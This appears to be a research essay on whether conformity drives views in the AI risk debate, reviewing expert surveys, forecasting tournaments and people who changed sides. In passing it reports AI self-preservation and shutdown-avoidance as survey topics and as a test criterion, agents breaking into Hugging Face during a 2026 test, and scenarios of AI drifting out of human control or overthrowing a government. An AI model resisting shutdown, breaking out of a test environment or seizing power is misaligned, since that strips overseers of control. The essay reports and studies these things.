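This design works best if the leader changes position when nothing else has happened that could change followers' minds. Trump's softer tone on AI in autumn 2026 is a poor test because it followed months of news about AI agents breaking into companies, which could have worried his supporters directly. Zuckerberg's retreat from open-source AI in July 2025 would have been a better test because it was partly a commercial decision. If a panel had asked open-source developers about the risks in June and August that year, it could have compared how views changed among those who admired Zuckerberg and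 those who didn't.

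## What do surveys and text studies show about the two camps?

Most researchers studying the AI debate have looked at what people believe and where they disagree, not whether they conform. Some of their results are still relevant to the five conformity signatures, although the people they studied were mostly academics, forecasters and podcast guests rather than accelerationists.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

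For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers who responded had taken part in one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each profession's average rating for seven of them. AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

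| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about. | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals. | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks. | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly. | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
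| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time. | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concluded that experts hold one of two world views. Some see AI as a "controllable tool" that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others see it as an "uncontrollable agent" that will try to preserve itself. The first group also wanted AGI sooner. People who wanted it soon gave the statement about switching AI off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

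The two clusters are less distinct than they sound. Field found them by drawing a network that linked any two answers with a correlation of at least 0.25, and did not use a formal method to sort people into groups. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The network also included only the statements with the strongest correlations, which would make any pattern look clearer. The correlations are also weak evidence of conformity, because these beliefs support one another. For example, someone who thinks AI will have no goals has good reason to think that people can switch it off.

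At least 20% of respondents held mixed views, assuming everyone answered both questions. They thought that people overstate catastrophic risks but also that researchers should be concerned about them. This combination is sensible, but it would be rare if experts adopted all of one camp's opinions together. The professions also barely differed on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves, which is central to the case for worrying.

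The sample contained very few safety researchers. All nine of their average ratings are consistent with a group of seven, in which one person answering a point higher would raise the average by 0.14. The sample probably contained few accelerationists too, since hardly anyone in industry thought safety work wastes time. Many of the sceptics seem to have doubted AI's power rather than trusted it, because only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI. AI has advanced so much since then that some of them have probably changed their minds.

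Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had only heard of it or had never heard of it. People who knew it better were slightly less likely to think the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

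Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and anyone who joins the AI safety community learns its vocabulary along with its conclusions. So even if experts who know the research are more worried, this doesn't show that sceptics would agree with them after reading it.

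The survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more worried, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field thinks this shows how firmly experts hold their world views. However, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also compared the texts with one another, not the reactions of the two clusters, so the experiment can't show whether optimists and pessimists judge the same text differently.

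### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse almost every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast gives guests hours to explain themselves, and they have included Andreessen, Verdon and Yudkowsky. The researchers first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

The models broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises and sorted these into causal claims, forecasts, facts, values and definitions. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, whether or not the two had met. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The models searched these contradictory pairs for root disagreements,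 those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other point.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs, as filters block spam. | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves. | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. | 38.6% | 19.0% |
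| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable. | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest are about definitions. About two-thirds of the root disagreements are therefore about causes or predictions. Guests stated many facts but disagreed about comparatively few, and they seldom disagreed about values.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun told Fridman that AI will improve gradually, that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and that many good AIs will protect us from bad ones. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and said that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction.

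If the camps mostly share values, their quarrel looks less tribal. But Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons guests give on podcasts may not be how they reached their opinions. A founder who picked up her optimism from friends would still defend it on air with claims about cause and effect. Speakers also left many values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later judgements about where two speakers disagreed.

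If people copied their views from one another, we might expect them to repeat the same few arguments. In the catalogue of arguments, the models identified 38 causal mechanisms behind the 87 optimistic conclusions and 32 behind the 106 pessimistic ones, so the pessimists repeated themselves slightly more. Twelve of them, for example, argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. The difference is small, though, and depends on which arguments the models grouped together. It may also arise because someone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how it would happen, while optimists can object to any step in the explanation.

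### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute paid optimists and pessimists about AI to argue for two months in spring 2023. The 11 "sceptics" had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

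The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, both groups could explain the other side's case well. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

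The two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, falling by a quarter in the concerned group and rising by a fifth among the sceptics, although the concerned group's change was much larger in percentage points. These small changes may have had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

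Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted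 long theoretical arguments. Like distrust of authority, this outlook could explain a set of beliefs without any group pressure.

The result most relevant to conformity is that each group's most informative question, among those due to be answered by 2030, was about other people's opinions. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, and for the concerned group, it was whether respected alignment researchers would. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk if those people do change their minds and if they don't.

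| Whose minds change by 2030? | Concerned group, if they change | Concerned group, if they don't | Sceptics, if they change | Sceptics, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

Each group expected to follow the people it already trusted. The concerned group also expected to move somewhat if superforecasters changed their minds, whereas the median sceptic expected not to move if alignment researchers changed theirs. This doesn't mean the sceptics were more closed-minded, because the question was presumably whether alignment researchers would become less worried, which wouldn't affect someone who was hardly worried to begin with.

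Rosenberg and colleagues think reasonable deference is a more likely explanation than social pressure, because if trusted people changed their minds, that would suggest they had learned something new. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group could keep a mistaken belief for years.

The 22 people were also only predicting what would change their minds. AI agents have since broken into real companies, so the researchers could ask the same people again and see whether the sceptics responded to dangerous behaviour as they had expected to.

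The sceptics are a poor substitute for accelerationists, because several of them found even their own low risk estimates worrying. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The researchers also chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* raises the possibility that personality matters too. The sceptics met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, which may mean they were more conscientious. One reader commented that a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate to 2% or 3%, while people who work on AI safety, to lower theirs, would have to give up the idea that their work is among the most important in history. By that reasoning, the concerned group's failure to change its estimates is more suspicious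 than the sceptics'. Most accelerationists probably have less at stake than AI safety researchers or the founders of AI companies.

### Later forecasts

The sceptics had all taken part in an earlier tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. If loyalty to a group had badly distorted one side's predictions, that side should have done worse. However, many of the experts specialised in subjects other than AI, and the 38 questions couldn't test anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

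The institute has since set up a much larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that few researchers had systematically mapped the full range of views on AI, among either experts or the public. The panel surveys experts, the public and superforecasters every month, so researchers can follow the same people as events unfold.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 in about nine months. The superforecasters had expected less from AI and raised their predictions more when it advanced quickly, which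 is consistent with responding to evidence.

This scale measures how much people expect AI to matter, not whether they expect it to do harm, so someone who expects extinction could choose the same score as Andreessen. The panel's experts were not mostly pessimists either, since 57.5% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. They answered before the break-ins of summer 2026.

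Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives another example of beliefs that tend to go together. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. Epoch AI points out that people needn't hold both beliefs, since someone could expect AI to do very well on tests but take decades to match people at everything else. But both predictions are about the speed of progress, so a forecaster could easily reach both from the same evidence.

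### Are there really two camps?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that dividing people into two sides hides most of what those people think. They write mainly about the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment, but they also list e/acc, d/acc, open-source developers, investors, regulators and others as separate groups. In their view, people disagree about whether intelligence can be measured, how much control anyone has over technology, and whether AI companies threaten democracy, among other things. They cite Andreessen's June 2023 essay as an example of a combination of views that fits neither side.

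If Bristow and colleagues are right, the clusters that a survey finds depend heavily on its questions. Suppose 1,000 people each answer yes or no to three questions: whether AI could escape human control, whether a few companies will gain too much power from it, and whether anyone should be free to download the best models. If the answers are unrelated and evenly split, there will be eight groups of about 125. But a survey that asks only about control, in three different ways, will find two groups of 500.

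Field's network was mostly about control and danger, so Field may have found the two ends of a single scale. Answers to related questions can correlate even when people don't fall into two distinct groups. Responses to one of Field's other statements support the plural view. More than half of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may deserve moral concern, and this had little connection with their other answers. Brooks asked more broadly what people on AI Twitter believe and found five groups.

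Koçak and colleagues' results also vary by subject. Pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions usually contradicted each other on existential risk, but only 37% did on jobs and 26% on human relationships. For example, one guest can say that AI companions relieve loneliness and another that human company is better, and both can be right. A simple division between optimists and pessimists therefore describes views on existential risk much better than views on AI in general.

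Bristow and colleagues did not survey anyone, so they haven't shown how common mixed views are. They also fear that the debate could actually split into two camps if people whose opinions fit neither side keep quiet.

Treating several groups as one can also hide conformity. Suppose everyone in a circle of investors agrees that the West must win the race with China, and everyone in a group of open-source developers agrees that every country should have the best models. A researcher who puts both groups in one camp of optimists will see plenty of disagreement and conclude that optimists think for themselves, even if everyone in each group copied their view from a friend.

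### The evidence for each signature

None of these studies directly compares conformity in the two camps. Rosenberg and colleagues come closest, because they asked both camps the same questions about what would change their minds. The table combines the results with some evidence from earlier sections. A dash marks a cell with no evidence from this research.

| Signature | People worried about AI | Other people who think the risk is low | Self-described accelerationists |
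|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated beliefs | Weak evidence for it. Field's "agent" beliefs are correlated, but they support one another. | Weak evidence for it. The same is true of Field's "tool" beliefs. | Weak evidence against it. An informal Twitter poll split about evenly between left and right. |
| Missing combinations | – | Some evidence against it. At least a fifth of Field's respondents thought the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned. | – |
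| Ties within the camp | Some evidence for it. Safety researchers mostly write papers with one another, but so do AI ethics researchers. | – | – |
| Following a leader | Some evidence for it. Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned group expected to follow alignment researchers. | Some evidence for it. The sceptics expected to follow superforecasters. | – |
| Unequal responses to the same evidence | Little sign of it. The group's odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter after eight weeks of debate. | Little sign of it. The group's odds rose by a fifth. | – |

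The first two groups look alike where researchers have measured them in the same way. Both hold loosely correlated beliefs, both expect to follow their own experts, and neither changed its mind much after a long debate. This is a reason to doubt claims that only the other side conforms, but the samples are too small to rule out a real difference.

Results for superforecasters may not apply to accelerationists, so most of the last column stays empty. The Forecasting Research Institute could start to fill it by asking its panel members whether they consider themselves accelerationists or part of the AI safety community, and who would lead them to change their minds by changing theirs first. It would probably have to recruit more accelerationists before doing this.

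## Who has changed sides, and why?

The debaters whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited barely changed their views in eight weeks, but some people do change their minds about AI. If a person holds all six of the optimists' claims, a single survey can't show which ones depend on which. If the person later gives one up, we can see which of the others they give up too.

Suppose an engineer who thinks AI is safe sees a worrying experiment and decides that a catastrophe is quite likely. She will probably become more supportive of regulation and warier of open release, since both follow fairly naturally from her new belief. If she soon changed her mind about nuclear power too, the experiment wouldn't explain that. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reversal looks more like the first kind of change. He stopped expecting superintelligence to be good for people but still expected it to be enormously powerful.

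The order of events is another clue, because a new job can't have caused a belief the engineer already held. But people can talk themselves into a belief while applying for a job, or hide a belief until they leave a job.

### The founders of Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents and aims eventually to automate all valuable work. Many effective altruists felt betrayed, because Epoch AI had received money from Open Philanthropy and had sought donors and staff in their community. One of the founders complained that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called them a "sellout and traitor" just for starting a company. A critic answered that the real offence was taking money from people who wanted AI to be safe, then allegedly using the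 results to speed it up. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported a simpler objection from members of the public, who were attacking Besiroglu for wanting to replace all human workers.

Barnett's change of mind is the easiest to follow because he wrote so much of it down. In 2023 he described how AI might go wrong even if it mostly did what people wanted. In this scenario, machines would take over nearly all work, people would keep their official positions but hand over the real power, and the machines' values would drift until the machines stopped obeying people. He called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad".

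By April 2024 Matthew Barnett was clearly on the optimists' side. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a thread of short posts he had added to for years, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation. He also said he spent a lot of time arguing against the case for AI risk. Mechanize wasn't founded until a year later, so the company can't have produced these views.

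It might still have hardened them. After the launch, a critic compared the 2023 comment with the founders' newer writing and accused them of inventing clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. Barnett replied that he had chosen his words poorly in 2023 and had always objected mainly to AIs seizing power by force, which he considers unlikely. If people hand power over willingly, through laws and contracts, he thinks the result will probably be good or at least morally neutral. He added that faster AI could save billions of lives through better medicine. His explanation may be accurate, but he gave it when he had a company to defend, and he didn't make that distinction in the 2023 comment.

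Barnett still considers himself an effective altruist in the ways that matter to him, such as using evidence, prioritizing the largest problems and caring about animals. The one belief he gave up is that AI should be slowed. He thinks slowing AI has become a "sacred" value in effective altruism that unites its members more than their other principles do, which would make it the test of membership.

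Besiroglu may never have been on the pessimists' side. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published when Mechanize launched, Besiroglu said he had helped start Epoch AI partly out of frustration with "bad thinking and arguments about where AI is going to go". Besiroglu had met Erdil years earlier in a chat group for a forecasting website, when he was a graduate student at Cambridge and Erdil was an undergraduate in Ankara, and later hired him. The two therefore had plenty of time to influence each other before they founded Mechanize.

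Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch AI and stayed there, moved in the same direction. He said he helped start the group to get more evidence about AI risk and became more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. He now supports faster development on the whole, though he worries about a few people gaining too much power. His case suggests that the change in views began in the research group, not in the start-up. It doesn't show whether the same data persuaded all the researchers or whether they persuaded one another.

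The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic who considers AI very dangerous, disagreed with most of the interview but thought the founders were acting on their beliefs. In *You Better Mechanize*, he concluded that anyone who thought AGI was far off and its problems easy to solve would naturally start such a company. But one AI safety researcher doubted that starting it was the most useful thing an altruist could do, even on the founders' own assumptions.

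The founders also had a lot to gain. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing paying around $1.5 billion to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that Google had completed the deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August. But the money can't explain what Barnett wrote in 2024.

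### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

The two best-known converts became more worried about AI. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further. In early 2023 he decided it might be much closer, and in May he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains, but he changed sides mainly because he came to suspect that computers already had the better method. Thousands of copies of an AI model can each learn something different and then share it almost immediately, because they all use the same set of numbers, while people have to teach one another slowly, in words.

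Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind before he left Google. He hadn't signed the spring 2023 open letter asking for a pause, and explained that he didn't want to criticise Google in public until he had quit. Anyone judging by his public statements would therefore have dated the change too late. At 75 he was also ready to retire, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have had.

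Yoshua Bengio did sign the letter. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He has since taken on new roles, including chairing the *International AI Safety Report* and founding LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. He has also written about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. Both men had a strong motive to reject that conclusion, so motivated reasoning is unlikely to explain their change of mind.

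Hinton and Bengio are old friends, so their changes of mind aren't fully independent evidence. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, knew both men just as well, having worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and alongside Bengio in the 1990s. LeCun saw ChatGPT too and remained an optimist, partly because he thinks language models lack abilities that human-level AI would need. If friendship explained the change, LeCun would probably have changed sides too.

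Both converts kept some of their optimistic beliefs. Hinton, for example, still expects AI to do a lot of good in medicine. Both men became more worried at about the same time as they shortened their forecasts, but the two changes need not go together.

### A new forecast or a new camp?

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November 2026 about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

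Patel was persuaded mostly by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research suits these models even better. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model cheaper to train or more capable, which a computer can measure.

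In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on 24 November, Patel still held that current AI is worse than people at almost everything because it lacks their basic ability to learn. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he pointed out, but it can't be his video editor. He now thinks that AI can speed up AI research despite this weakness, and that the research will then remove it. He revised one step in his reasoning and kept the rest, as we would expect from someone responding to evidence.

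It is less clear whether Patel's view of the danger changed. Someone could accept everything he says about speed and conclude only that cures for diseases will come sooner. In the same month he interviewed Paul Christiano, who gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Patel's choice of guests suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether his own p(doom) has risen.

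SiliconANGLE lists Patel among Mechanize's investors, so he also had a financial interest. But he had already invested when he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, so the stake doesn't easily explain why he later changed his forecast.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is usually presented as the person with the long forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he discusses a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself so efficiently that it makes perhaps ten years' progress in six months without extra chips. He gives this a 10–20% chance within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts many people in the AI safety community have followed, puts the chance above 50%.

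Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan. They disagreed about what the plan should be, as Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how well future AIs will treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. A pessimist who persuaded Erdil to accept a shorter forecast would still have to persuade him that future AIs may treat people badly.

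Erdil's timeline has also become much shorter. When Mechanize launched, he and Besiroglu thought AGI was about 30 years away, or around 2055. His median date for full automation is now 2040. The two milestones aren't identical, but he seems to have moved his forecast about 15 years earlier in 19 months, probably a bigger change than Patel's. Nobody describes Erdil as a convert, because he started from such a late date and his opinion about pausing still puts him with the optimists.

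People can also change jobs without adopting their new organisation's views. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

### Who has given up e/acc?

Very few people have explained in public why they stopped calling themselves e/accs. The April 2026 essay that declared the movement mostly dead doesn't name anyone who renounced the label. One person who replied thought some e/accs were disillusioned and others were delighted with how things had gone, but gave no examples.

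People can delete "e/acc" from their profiles without explaining why. A founder might do it because AI has begun to frighten her, because her customers dislike the label, or because it looks dated. Joe Reeve, who founded London's Future House, moved on to campaigning for British economic growth, but it isn't clear that his beliefs changed.

People who leave the AI safety community are much more likely than people who leave e/acc to write a long post about it and argue with people who reply. That makes the safety community look as if it loses more members, even if the opposite is true. An archive of Twitter profiles could show how many people removed the e/acc label and when, but finding out why would take interviews.

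### The break-in and the resignation

Two events in 2026 gave both camps something new to respond to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The table compares some prominent people's responses with their earlier positions.

| Who | Earlier position | Response in 2026 |
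|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis | Signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Called for slower development after the summer's break-ins |
| Elon Musk | Signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, then founded xAI | Called for slower development after the summer's break-ins |
| David Sacks | Said in November 2025 that EA billionaires had manufactured distrust of AI | Suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" |
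| Emil Michael | Helped to lead talks in which the Pentagon rejected the extra safeguards that Anthropic wanted | Dismissed Coxon's warning as a collection of fears |

Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon's post within days. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views when he mentioned it at a defence conference on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and described the post as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and the government could limit the harm.

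Michael talked about people's fear of change and did not address Coxon's claim that companies were racing to build AI that improves itself. He had other reasons to be dismissive. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and that the two sides were in court. But Coxon was also attacking Anthropic, so an official who cared only about the dispute could have quoted the warning against the company. Michael rejected it, which suggests that he objected to the idea of an AI catastrophe as well as to Anthropic.

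Altman, Hassabis and Musk came closer to a concession, since their companies were building the systems they now wanted to slow down. But all three had said years earlier that AI might cause a catastrophe. They changed their minds more about the right speed, or at least about what to say in public, than about the danger. Donald Trump's softer tone that autumn also concerned policy. He accepted the idea of guardrails but didn't say how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

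Some people who fear AI made distinctions that Coxon's post did not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Optimists and pessimists could each quote only the part that supports their view.

These responses can't show how ordinary accelerationists reacted, because they come from a handful of public figures, most of whom had a company or a policy to defend. An engineer who read about the break-in and quietly became more worried wouldn't have appeared in the news.

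People could also honestly disagree about what the events showed. A pessimist could see the break-in as AI agents pursuing a goal in ways their developers never wanted, while an optimist could see it as a badly isolated test that people noticed and can learn from. Coxon's warning added less new evidence because it was mostly about what people inside AI companies believe, and hundreds of them had already signed letters saying similar things. A warning is more likely to be sincere if the person giving it has given up a good job, but that doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

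These reactions would be easier to judge if people had said beforehand what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their debaters to do that in 2023. Sacks and Michael made no such commitment before the summer of 2026, so their reactions did not break one.

### Changes that nobody announces

Famous converts are a poor sample of the people who change their minds. Hinton could afford to retire, and Barnett enjoys arguing in public. Journalists also prefer some stories to others. Suppose 100 people in the AI industry become more worried about AI and another 100 become less worried. If 5% of the first group resign with a public warning and 1% of the second group write about their new optimism, readers will hear of five people who became more worried and one who became less worried, and will wrongly think the industry as a whole is growing more worried.

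People's own accounts of when they changed their minds are also unreliable. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing pupils between districts to integrate schools. The students later joined discussions with someone who argued persuasively for the other side. Many changed their minds and then tended to remember having held their new opinion from the start. An accelerationist who says "I was never really worried" may likewise be sincere but mistaken. Dated posts are better evidence than memories, although two people can read the same old post differently, as Barnett and his critic did.

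Most changes are probably small and leave little trace. In the arguments over Mechanize, one commenter who had thought AI would be very easy to align grew less sure after seeing two models released in early 2025. Another said that, like Sevilla, they were becoming more sceptical of the risk. Elsewhere, an effective altruist admitted to having once considered AI "a nothingburger". They now thought the AI safety community had been right about how fast AI would progress, but left open whether the community had done much to reduce the danger. None of the three resigned from anything or changed what they called themselves.
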